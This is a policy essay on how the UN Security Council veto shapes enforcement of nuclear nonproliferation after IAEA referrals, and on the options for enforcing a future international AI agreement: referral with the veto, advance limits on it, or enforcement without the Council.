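# The Security Council Veto in Nonproliferation Enforcement, Efforts to Restrain It, and the Choice for an AI Agreement

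## How an inspection finding reaches the Security Council and what a veto can stop

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and can order sanctions or the use of force and make the order binding on every UN member. Five of the fifteen (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten. Any permanent member can block such an order by voting against it, which is called a veto.

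Nuclear nonproliferation relies on the Security Council to impose penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes and reports a state to the Council when it concludes that the state has broken its obligations. Governments that wanted a binding agreement on advanced AI would have to decide whether to copy this arrangement or have someone other than the Council decide the penalty when inspectors find a violation.

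An AI agreement could handle a reported violation in three ways. It could send the case to the Security Council as it now works, veto included. It could send the case to the Council but ask the permanent members to promise in advance not to use the veto in such cases. Or it could leave the Council out and have its own members impose the penalty. No binding AI agreement of this kind exists, so the evidence on all three options comes from other fields, mostly the nuclear one.

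### From the inspectors to the Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out how a case reaches the Security Council. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency and must pass the report to its 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board formally decides that noncompliance has occurred, that decision is called a noncompliance finding. The Board then calls on the state to put things right "forthwith" and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. This reporting step is called the referral, and it carries no penalty.

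Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance, though six countries had by then been reported to the Council for it. He takes the term to mean a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the treaty. Inspectors are unlikely to find an actual bomb, so the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement chose a lower standard of proof. Paragraph 19 of the agreement allows the Board to report a state when the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. A state can also be in noncompliance just for refusing to cooperate. But Carlson does not think the agency can infer a weapons purpose only from what it doesn't know. He argues that the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and that the agency has to seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers.

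No state has a veto on the Board, which decides these questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The Board can also delay a referral. It found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 but put off the referral for fifteen months to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Russia and China opposed the referral, but it passed by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

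A less familiar provision of the Statute, Article III.B.4, also requires the agency to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even if no one has broken an agreement. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran relied on both articles, as the UK government (2025) explained when introducing it. Drafters of an AI agreement might want a similar provision for dangerous developments that its rules don't cover.

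The IAEA has some limited power to act directly. If a state fails to correct its conduct within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance from the agency or from other members, and it can call for the return of materials and equipment. The Board can only recommend suspending a state's membership rights. The General Conference, in which all members vote, must agree by two thirds that the state has "persistently violated" its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which looked at five security agreements for lessons about AI, therefore slightly overstates the agency's limits when it concludes that the IAEA has no authority to act directly and can only inform the Council and its own members.

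These penalties hurt a state that depends on the agency's help, but most of them would barely affect one that builds its own reactors and centrifuges. The Council matters in such cases because only it can adopt measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions or force once the Council has found a threat to peace. Every UN member must then carry out any trade bans, asset freezes or travel bans under its own law. The General Assembly can recommend such steps but cannot require them.

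### How the Council votes

A referral does not oblige the Council to do anything. Someone has to get the matter onto the agenda, then draft a resolution and negotiate it. The Council usually votes within 24 hours once the draft is finished, or "in blue" as diplomats call it, according to Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024).

Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced in the UN's *Vote and Majority Required*, requires the votes of any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members for procedural decisions. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

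The Council has never applied those words literally, which would require all five permanent members to vote yes. Sievers and Daws, in *Update Website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, trace the practice of not counting an abstention as a veto to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain and the Council treated the draft as adopted. The International Court of Justice endorsed this practice in 1971. In 1973, a resolution on a Middle East conference passed with ten votes, none from a permanent member. So a permanent member that dislikes a measure, but not enough to be seen blocking it, can abstain and let it pass.

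Suppose inspectors under an AI agreement report that a state has hidden a large computing cluster, and a draft resolution would ban the export of advanced chips to that state. Ten Council members vote in favour, including four permanent members, and four elected members abstain. If the fifth permanent member also abstains, the resolution passes 10-0-5 and the ban binds every country, including those that abstained. If it votes no, the resolution fails 10-1-4. The same tally would be enough to approve a meeting about the cluster, because that vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed.

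A draft resolution with only eight votes in favour fails however the permanent members vote. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) does not count a permanent member's negative vote on such a draft as a veto.

In 2026, two Security Council votes on Iran sanctions had the same tally but different results. In March, the Council voted 11-2, with two abstentions, to go ahead with a meeting about its Iran sanctions committee. China and Russia voted against, but the meeting took place, according to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council's work. In September, a draft to renew the panel of experts on Iran sanctions also received an 11-2-2 vote, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

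The line between procedural and substantive decisions is partly a matter of habit. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) lists the decisions that members now accept as procedural, including setting the agenda, calling or suspending meetings, and inviting speakers. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a longer list that included creating subsidiary organs. If the Council had applied that recommendation to expert panels, the September vote would have gone the other way. Procedural proposals still need nine votes, and six of the twelve that members put to a procedural vote between 2014 and February 2020 failed.

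Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) documents that Council members have almost never observed this duty since 1960. The duty does not cover Chapter VII measures such as sanctions, so a permanent member that broke an AI agreement could veto sanctions against itself.

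### Blocking after the resolution

A permanent member that lets a sanctions resolution pass still has several chances to obstruct the sanctions later. To run them, the Council normally creates a committee of all fifteen members, which decides whom to add to the sanctions list and whom to exempt. Many committees also have a panel of experts, independent investigators who report to them on violations. The UN Secretary-General appointed the eight members of the North Korea panel, which was created in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

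| Decision | Who takes it | Rule | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance finding and referral | IAEA Board | Simple majority | No |
| Agenda item or meeting | Council | Nine votes | No |
| Sanctions resolution | Council | Nine votes, no permanent member against | Yes |
| Renewal of sanctions or of a panel | Council | Nine votes, no permanent member against | Yes |
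| Approval of experts | Sanctions committee | Consensus | Yes, and so can any elected member |
| Listings and committee reports | Sanctions committee | Consensus | Yes, and so can any elected member |

Renewals are the easiest target for a veto because a mandate with an end date lapses if the Council adopts nothing. A permanent member that opposes the mandate need only wait for that date and veto the renewal. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes how the sanctions on Mali, which the Council set up in 2017, ended this way after a Russian veto in 2023.

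A less visible way to obstruct sanctions enforcement is to hold up the appointment of experts. In September 2021 the news agency AP (2021) reported that Russia was refusing to approve experts for several African sanctions panels, arguing that the proposed teams were geographically unbalanced and some members were not impartial. The sanctions stayed in force, but investigations in South Sudan, Congo and the Central African Republic fell behind. Russia later held up the Central African Republic panel until December 2023, leaving the experts only until the following July to deliver their final report.

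The committees decide by consensus, so each of the fifteen members effectively has a veto. Under the guidelines that the UN (2023) published for its Haiti committee, every decision requires consensus, and if the chair cannot broker one, the chair may refer the matter to the Council, where the ordinary veto applies. Committees handle much of their business in writing, and a proposal passes if no member objects before a deadline. In the North Korea committee, the deadline was normally five working days, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*, which dates from around 2018. A member that was not ready to agree could place a "hold" on a proposal, usually for up to six months, with a possible extension of three more.

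China and Russia maintain that the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee no longer exists, because in their view UN sanctions on Iran expired in October 2025. Security Council Report found that in the nine months to June 2026, the committee failed to approve a US update to the sanctions list, a slate of eight experts and its own activity report, apparently because the two countries objected. In the same period it considered thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none. The committee could therefore still loosen sanctions in individual cases but not tighten them.

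That quarrel then spread to committees unrelated to Iran. The Council treats the chairs of all its subsidiary bodies as one package, which the permanent members must approve. China and Russia would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and France, the UK and the US insisted on including it. As a result, no committee had a chair for the first half of 2026, the longest such gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council's rotating presidents handled only select, urgent tasks, and committees went without expert briefings between published reports. If the Council ever had a committee for AI sanctions, its chair would presumably be part of the same package, so a dispute about another country could delay the appointment, and a dispute about the AI committee could delay the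 others.

### Threatened vetoes

Often a permanent member does not have to vote. It tells the sponsors that it would vote no, and they either withdraw the draft or weaken it until the member drops its objection. Diplomats call this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto.

A veto threat that stops a draft before a vote leaves almost no trace. According to Security Council Report's study of the veto, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments through the end of 2025, but that count excludes abandoned drafts. Sponsors usually wait until they expect a draft to pass before circulating it as an official Council document, so a draft abandoned before then has no number, date or recorded vote. Hints of a veto are even harder to document than outright threats.

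The count is also misleading because it depends on which drafts sponsors put to a vote. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) notes that sponsors sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to show support for a cause and to put each member's position on record. A rise in vetoes may therefore mean that the permanent members have become more obstructive, or that sponsors have become less willing to withdraw drafts that face a veto. A subject with no vetoes may be one on which nobody put a draft to a vote.

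Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group that monitored the UN, argued that permanent members use the hidden veto to keep crises such as those in Chechnya, Tibet and Northern Ireland off the Council's agenda. The rules give them no such power, because the veto does not apply to agenda votes. Nine members could force a meeting, but they probably see little point in antagonising a permanent member over a discussion that cannot end in a resolution.

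Security Council Report has proposed that a think tank or university keep a log of veto threats, recording who made each one, how, and against what text. It expects some accounts to conflict, with a sponsor certain it heard a threat and the permanent member denying it made one.

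## The case for enforcing an AI agreement through the Security Council

Defenders of sending breaches of an AI agreement to the Security Council would argue that no other body can bind every country. They would also argue that, although a single permanent member can easily block the Council, a penalty opposed by a great power would not work well anyway. Few writers on AI have made this case at length. Most of it comes from the UN Charter, the diplomats who drafted it, and political scientists who study why governments still seek the Council's approval.

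### Binding countries that never joined

A treaty binds only the states that join it. This is a serious weakness for an AI agreement, because a developer that faced limits at home could rent or build computing capacity in a country that had stayed out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, with GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, available in 30 of them.

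The Council could close this gap. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, including members that had no vote on them. If the Council banned chip exports to a state, countries outside the AI agreement would have to apply the ban too. The Council has even used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The requirement binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

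Article 103 also makes duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other international agreement. In 1992, the Council ordered sanctions to make Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation security treaty allowed it to try the men at home. The International Court of Justice refused it interim protection, on the provisional view that the duty to obey the Council came first. Under a Council ban, a chipmaking country could likewise stop deliveries even if a trade treaty required them.

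None of this helps until the Council finds a threat to peace and adopts a resolution. It has read that phrase broadly, and in 2014 it applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A dangerous training run could probably qualify too, if no permanent member used its veto.

Courts can also block the measures that carry out UN sanctions. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure that applied a UN asset freeze to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no fair chance to contest it. A UN sanctions list that named AI companies or researchers would invite similar challenges. Still, the Council's legal reach is probably its hardest advantage to copy. A coalition can threaten to cut off outsiders that help a violator, but it cannot legally require them to stop.

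### Why the great powers got a veto

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China sponsored the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the Charter. They brought a voting formula that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had settled at Yalta, and smaller countries wanted to know what it would let the great powers block. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from the Australian delegation, describes how New Zealand put the question to the sponsors in a committee debate that began on 17 May. Only Alexander Cadogan of the United Kingdom answered, giving his personal opinion that the veto would not stop the Council from investigating a dispute.

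A subcommittee then sent the sponsors written questions, and the great powers worked out a joint reply. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) show the Americans reviewing a draft on 26 May, closely enough to consider whether "responsibility" should be singular. Newspapers printed the reply in June, and the United Nations reproduces it in its digest of practice under Article 27.

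The joint reply rejected Cadogan's position. The sponsors argued that an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended with the Council having to use force, so the veto had to apply from the investigation onward. They also argued that nobody could expect the permanent members, who would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace, to act on a decision they had opposed. They added that the new rule would obstruct action less than the League of Nations' rule, which had let every member of the League's Council block it.

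Another, blunter argument for the veto was that it kept the organisation from giving an order that could start a world war, or that nobody would dare to carry out. Edward Stettinius, who had led the US delegation, told the Senate that summer that if one of the five turned aggressor, a major war would follow whatever the voting rules. Outvoting the Soviet Union or the United States would commit everyone else to trying to stop it without giving them the means.

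This reasoning applies quite directly to AI. Gomes cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. So the two states most able to break an AI agreement dangerously both have vetoes and nuclear weapons. Defenders can fairly say that a coalition without a veto would have just as much trouble forcing either of them to shut down a data centre. If so, the agreement has to rest on the great powers' consent with or without a veto, and the Council would enforce it against everyone else.

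But the veto covers much more than this logic requires. It applies to a trade ban as well as to an invasion, and a permanent member can use it to protect an ally or client as well as itself. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the global ban on those weapons, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban. Russia backed Syria in the Security Council, which adopted no stricter measures. Yet sanctions on Syria seem very unlikely to have started a war between the great powers.

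An AI agreement would have the same problem. Suppose a small state hosts a hidden computing cluster and relies on a permanent member for arms and investment. That member could veto any penalty, even one that did not affect its own territory or data centres. A developer planning to break the rules would therefore have reason to operate in a state with close ties to a permanent member.

Defenders reply that a sanction opposed by a major power would be evaded anyway. If China rejects a chip ban, Chinese firms can go on supplying the target, and a resolution passed over China's objection would do little to stop them. Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Defenders also note that permanent members do not always protect their friends, since Russia and China voted for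 sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010.

The reply works for some vetoes and not for others, because only a major supplier could seriously undermine a chip ban. China makes its own AI chips, so its opposition could ruin one. But on the Epoch AI estimates, France, Russia and the United Kingdom share roughly the last tenth of the world's capacity with every other country, so they would struggle to replace what a sanctioned state had lost. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, could wreck a ban without having a veto. The list of veto holders, set in 1945, is therefore a poor guide to which chip bans would hold. A leaky ban may also be worth having if it makes a forbidden training run slower and more expensive.

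### Approval as a signal

Governments often go to great trouble to win the Council's approval for things they could do without it. Erik Voeten, a political scientist, tried to explain why in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He argued that governments and citizens want the Council to reassure them about the consequences of using force, and especially about whether a powerful state is staying within limits that other states will accept. In his view, they don't expect it to act as an impartial court, which it isn't.

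His explanation depends on coordination. When the United States proposes to attack a country, every other government has to decide whether to help, stand aside or resist, and its best choice depends on what the rest will do. A Council vote gives them all the same public cue. If the Council approves, they know that the powers with most reason to object have let the action pass, so it is fairly safe to cooperate. If it doesn't, they have grounds to treat the action as an abuse of power. On this account, the veto is part of what makes approval valuable, because approval would be less informative if a majority could outvote the objectors.

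Some evidence suggests that publics respond too. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004), Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that US presidents gained as much as nine points more in approval during a military dispute when the Council supported them.

AI enforcement might need this kind of reassurance more than most enforcement does, because the most likely penalty, cutting off a country's chip supply, looks just like commercial rivalry. China already makes this accusation. At a Council meeting in September 2025, its representative condemned "severing supply chains" and putting "high fences around a small yard", a phrase US officials had used for their own technology controls. If the United States and its allies alone cut off a state for hiding a computing cluster, other countries could reasonably suspect them of protecting their own companies.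 That suspicion would be much harder to sustain if China had voted for the ban or at least not vetoed it.

But Voeten was writing about military force, and mostly about American force. Washington has restricted chip exports for years without asking the Council, so it plainly doesn't think such coercion needs the Council's approval. A veto is also a signal, and an accused state would cite it for years. In 1999 NATO expected Russia to veto any resolution authorising force over Kosovo, so it bombed Yugoslavia without seeking one. Russia then proposed a resolution demanding a halt, which lost by 12 votes to 3, and NATO governments could point to that result as a kind of endorsement. Members of an AI agreement who meant to act regardless might likewise do better to avoid a vote they expected to lose.

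### How AI proposals treat referral

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", but most of them focus on inspections and safety standards and say less about what follows a violation. The plan by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closest to copying the way the IAEA Board reports violations to the Security Council. A first violation would bring mandatory correction and closer monitoring. If violations continued, the offender would lose its certification, and with it access to computing infrastructure that the regime governs. Serious or repeated violations would go to a "multilateral enforcement body", and participating states might then respond with export controls.

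Gomes does not say whether that body would be the Council or something new, and does not discuss the veto. The plan requires several parties to authorise remote controls on chips, possibly by each supplying a cryptographic signature, so that no single government could switch off another's hardware. If every major power had to sign, each would again have a veto, in this case over the use of those controls.

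In their case studies of dual-use agreements, Wasil and colleagues treat referral to the Security Council as an open question. They warn that reliance on an outside body can end in deadlock, as it did over Syria, and they list Russia's vetoes among the reasons that case stayed largely unresolved. They ask how much an AI institution should do itself and how much it should depend on the Council or on individual member states. In a separate essay, Wasil also cites Russia's veto power and argues that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to account for such failures.

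Other proposals give the power to penalise to someone other than the Security Council. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. A draft agreement against superintelligence leaves enforcement to its members. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a regulatory body that could respond to violations by denying access to chipmaking components and triggering export controls and coordinated sanctions. Their one use for the Council is its consolidated sanctions list, which cloud companies would check customers against before renting them large amounts of computing power.

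This role is modest but suits the Council's legal reach, and cloud providers in many countries already screen customers against such lists. Vetoes and committee objections could still keep violators of an AI agreement off the list.

### The Council's own debates on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024. Members also organised informal sessions, including one on disinformation and hate speech, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

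South Korea called the third formal meeting for 24 September 2025 and asked governments to consider what role the Council should have. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that South Korea was not seeking a decision. All five permanent members spoke, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) contains an automatic transcript of their remarks.

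China was the most supportive of a role for the Council. Its representative called that role in AI governance "indispensable" and wanted the Council to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. But he also attacked restrictions on technology supply, which would be the most obvious penalty for breaking an AI agreement. China's support is therefore weak evidence that it would vote for a chip ban.

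The United States took the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted how different this sounded from Washington's position less than a year earlier, when the United States hosted its own Council meeting on AI.

Russia doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. Its representative complained that Western states had too many of the fifteen seats and might use them to lock in their technological lead. He said Russia wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate work on AI, but he preferred bodies in which all countries take part, and he called it "at the very least premature" to bring AI's effects on disarmament and nonproliferation to the Council. Russia's doubt about the mandate matters for the referral idea because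 the Council cannot order sanctions unless it first accepts that an AI violation threatens peace.

France said the Council had "a specific role to play" and tied that role to conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. The United Kingdom spoke about risks and resilience in general terms. None of the five permanent members mentioned the veto or proposed that the Council enforce an AI agreement. Poland, which was not on the Council, came closest to proposing enforcement. The Polish president thought the Council could write rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on the use of AI against people.

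Bruun and colleagues point out that the UN keeps military and civilian AI largely separate. Its new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI deal only with the civilian side. An agreement on training advanced models would fit neither category well, because the work is mostly commercial but the feared consequences include weapons and loss of control.

The permanent members' later behaviour gives defenders little further support. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with five abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI. The United States and Russia both voted against. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the Council took up AI again on 2 September 2026 in an informal dialogue, a format in which it cannot adopt a resolution.

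## The case for using the Council but limiting the veto in advance

Some reformers want to keep the Security Council's power to bind every country but stop a single permanent member from blocking a penalty. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members must ratify. These reformers instead ask the five to agree, before any violation comes up, to limit their use of the veto.

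Their premise is that a government may accept a general rule that it would refuse to apply to a current case. Russia would not promise today to let the Council punish Iran, but it might make that promise about whichever state next hides a nuclear programme. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, has argued this for years. In *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (2011), he predicted that talks would be "easier and less acrimonious" behind a "veil of ignorance" about which states the rule would hit.

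### Whether a state can foresee its clients

The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. But a permanent member always knows that it will have a veto, which countries buy its weapons, and which of them might want a bomb.

When Goldschmidt first published his idea in January 2006, the obvious candidates were North Korea and Iran. China had already sent North Korea fuel oil to replace suspended American deliveries and had threatened to veto any resolution against North Korea, as he recounted in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006). That July, Russia and China insisted on keeping Chapter VII out of a resolution on North Korea's missile tests. They feared that the United States would use it to justify acting alone, according to Mutalov's *UN Security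 Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025).

Governments find it harder to predict which states they will want to protect over longer periods. In February 2006, Russia and China voted on the IAEA Board to report Iran to the Council. In September 2026, they and Niger cast the only votes against referring it again, according to *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) by FDD, a Washington advocacy institute. A Russian official listing in 2006 the states Moscow would want to protect in twenty years might well have left out Iran. So the premise is weak for a promise that will matter next year and more plausible for one meant to last decades. Even then, a cautious government could keep its veto as insurance because it does not know whom it will need to protect.

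The premise is weaker for AI in one respect. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so a rule about safeguards violations by non-nuclear states would never apply to them. An AI agreement would presumably have to bind the United States and China, the two leading developers, and each would know that inspectors might accuse its own companies first.

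### What each design asks of a permanent member

Reformers have proposed or tried at least four kinds of limit on the veto, which differ widely in how much a permanent member has to give up.

| Design | What a permanent member agrees to | Can it still block a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of restraint | Not to use the veto in situations described beforehand | Yes, by breaking its promise |
| Duty to explain | To face a public debate after each veto | Yes |
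| Abstention by a party to the dispute | Not to vote on a dispute it is part of | Yes, if it ignores the duty or if only its ally stands accused |
| Penalty agreed beforehand | To approve the penalty once, before anyone stands accused | Not if the penalty starts without another vote |

France and Mexico have promoted a promise by permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Since 2022, General Assembly resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly to hold a debate after each veto. Both measures leave the veto legally intact and rely on embarrassment to discourage its use. A permanent member that had made a similar promise about AI violations could also claim that the promise did not cover the case before the Council.

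### Abstention by a party to the dispute

Article 27(3) of the Charter already requires Council members to abstain from voting on some decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under Article 52(3), which encourages settlement through regional bodies. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists the other conditions for this duty: the decision must be substantive, a dispute must exist, and the member must be a party to it.

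The duty to abstain excludes Chapter VII measures, which fits the bargain of 1945. Under Chapter VI the Council mostly makes recommendations, so a great power risks little by abstaining. If it had to abstain from a Chapter VII vote, the Council could impose binding sanctions on it.

Security Council Report found only six countries that had ever followed even this narrow rule. The United Kingdom followed it most often, abstaining thirteen times in 1947 on disputes with Albania and Egypt. India and Pakistan followed it most consistently. Each stayed out of every vote on their dispute while it sat on the Council in the early 1950s. The last country to follow it was Argentina, in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina.

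Other members rarely press the point. In 1946 the Netherlands asked whether the parties to a dispute over Greece should vote, but the sponsors withdrew their drafts before anyone had to answer. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine, and the Council did not discuss the rule. Australia and Ukraine called for the rule's revival that October in a general debate on working methods, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council). Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has prompted new legal work on the subject, including an article by Akira Kato announced in International Law Reporter (2025).

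To be useful for AI, the duty would have to cover both sanctions and patrons. Council members have at times debated whether "party" includes a state that gives another substantial diplomatic, political and military support, but have never settled the question. The drafters of an AI agreement could write a broader duty into their own treaty. A permanent member that voted no anyway would break that treaty, but the Council would probably still count the veto, because the Charter prevails over other agreements.

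### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt wanted the Council to decide the consequences of a violation before any state committed one. It would adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII that named no country and applied to any state the IAEA found in noncompliance.

His 2006 version would have authorised three steps automatically. Inspectors would get access to any place, data or person. The state would have sixty days to accept safeguards that stayed in force even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also have to stop enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for ten years, and the Council could extend that period.

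By July 2008, when he gave a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives a full draft in *Saving the NPT and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2008), the plan worked in stages:

1. Once the IAEA reported a state for noncompliance, the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a resolution giving inspectors immediate access to sites, people, documents and equipment.
2. If the IAEA's Director General could not report full compliance within 60 days, the Council would adopt a second resolution. The state would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and even theoretical research on them.
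3. If the next report, due within another 60 days, still showed defiance, the Council would adopt a third resolution ordering all countries to stop military supplies and cooperation.

A defiant state could therefore face an arms cut-off about four months after the first resolution. The actual process with Iran was far slower. The Director General reported Iran's breaches in November 2003, the Board found it in noncompliance in September 2005, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium in December 2006. Goldschmidt's *Safeguards Noncompliance* defends the arms cut-off as a strong deterrent that would not hurt ordinary citizens. Goldschmidt also wanted a second standing resolution that would treat leaving the treaty after a noncompliance finding as a threat to peace.

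The 2008 draft is less automatic than Goldschmidt makes it sound. Every stage needs a new Council resolution, whereas the 2006 version would have needed no further vote. A permanent member could veto any of these resolutions. Doing so would defy the Council's earlier decision, but it would still block the arms cut-off. In practice, the draft is a promise of restraint in stronger legal language.

Franck (2002), in *Inspections and Their Enforcement*, had already suggested a way around this problem, writing about military enforcement after the crises in Kosovo and Iraq. The Council would agree beforehand on the consequence of a breach. It would later decide by any nine votes whether a breach had occurred, treating that vote as procedural so that no permanent member could veto it. The permanent members could veto the arrangement only while designing it.

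Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, liked Goldschmidt's idea but doubted it would work. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (2009), he found no convincing legal reason why the Council couldn't commit itself in advance. He worried mainly that if penalties followed automatically from a noncompliance finding, the real decision would move to the IAEA Board, where he had watched governments spend years avoiding a report on Iran.

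The Board's record supports his view. In February 1993 it left the word "non-compliance" out of a resolution on North Korea to avoid escalation, as Mutalov describes. It never made a finding against South Korea or Egypt, although Goldschmidt thought both cases warranted one. If a finding led to an arms cut-off and not just a referral, the Board would have even more reason to avoid making one.

Goldschmidt believed that a standing resolution would have prevented the deal that France, Germany and the United Kingdom struck with Iran in October 2003. Iran offered a limited, voluntary pause in enrichment, and the three governments tacitly agreed not to support a referral. His claim seems optimistic, because the resolution would have applied only after the Board made a finding, and the three governments could still have bargained over whether the Board made one.

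Ford also objected that a state caught with a secret plant could escape punishment too easily, by opening the plant and satisfying inspectors' demands while keeping what it had learned. He compared this to letting a burglar who gets caught buy what he stole. An AI developer caught hiding a training run might likewise declare the run and keep the model. Ford aimed this objection mainly at a harsher plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official, which would have cut off all trade in week three and reached military action by week nine. He thought the Council might accept a modest version that only gave inspectors more powers.

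The Council did not adopt even that. Goldschmidt knew he needed the support of all five permanent members, and he hoped Russia would agree because Vladimir Putin had said he favoured stronger nonproliferation rules. Ford doubted that Russia and China would give up the ability to protect a state like Iran. Their unwillingness to do so is the most likely reason for the failure, though Goldschmidt also expected many non-nuclear states to resist tougher measures until the nuclear powers made more progress on disarmament.

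In September 2009 the Council adopted resolution 1887 instead. It emphasised that noncompliance should come to the Council's attention but attached no automatic consequence to it. The draft text (UN Security Council, 2009) "calls upon" states to refrain from nuclear tests and to negotiate a ban on producing material for weapons. Governments ordinarily read that phrase as a request.

### Reversing the default rule

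A penalty agreed beforehand avoids the veto only if it can start without another Council vote. Whether it can depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the Council adopts nothing.

Suppose inspectors under an AI agreement report that a state has hidden a large computing cluster. Eleven Council members want to ban chip exports to that state, two permanent members oppose the ban, and two elected members abstain. Under the ordinary rule, supporters propose a resolution imposing the ban. It gets two more votes than the nine it needs, but the two permanent members veto it and the state goes on receiving chips.

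Now suppose the Council had decided years earlier that such a ban would begin thirty days after the inspectors' report unless the Council voted to cancel it. This time the two opponents need a resolution to stop it. Their draft gets two votes in favour and eleven against, with two abstentions. It needed nine votes in favour, so the ban now takes effect, even though every government has the same opinion as before.

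An automatic ban also shifts the power to block from permanent members that oppose the ban to those that support it. If the evidence turned out to be thin and fourteen members wanted to cancel the ban, the remaining member, if permanent, could veto the cancellation, and the ban would begin against the wishes of the other fourteen. As Ford pointed out, the permanent members normally have to agree before the Council can act, but under an automatic system they would have to agree to stop the action.

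The snapback rule for Iran, which the Council adopted in 2015, limited the veto in advance. In September 2025, a draft to continue Iran's sanctions relief received only four votes in favour, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025), so it would have failed even without a veto.

The snapback is also weak evidence for the veil of ignorance argument, because Russia and China knew it would apply to Iran when they accepted it. They did so as part of a bargain that lifted existing sanctions on Iran. A similar bargain might be possible for AI if, say, the United States offered wider access to advanced chips in return for an automatic ban on violators. But the snapback only restored sanctions that the Council had already approved. No such sanctions exist for AI, so the permanent members would have to write new ones.

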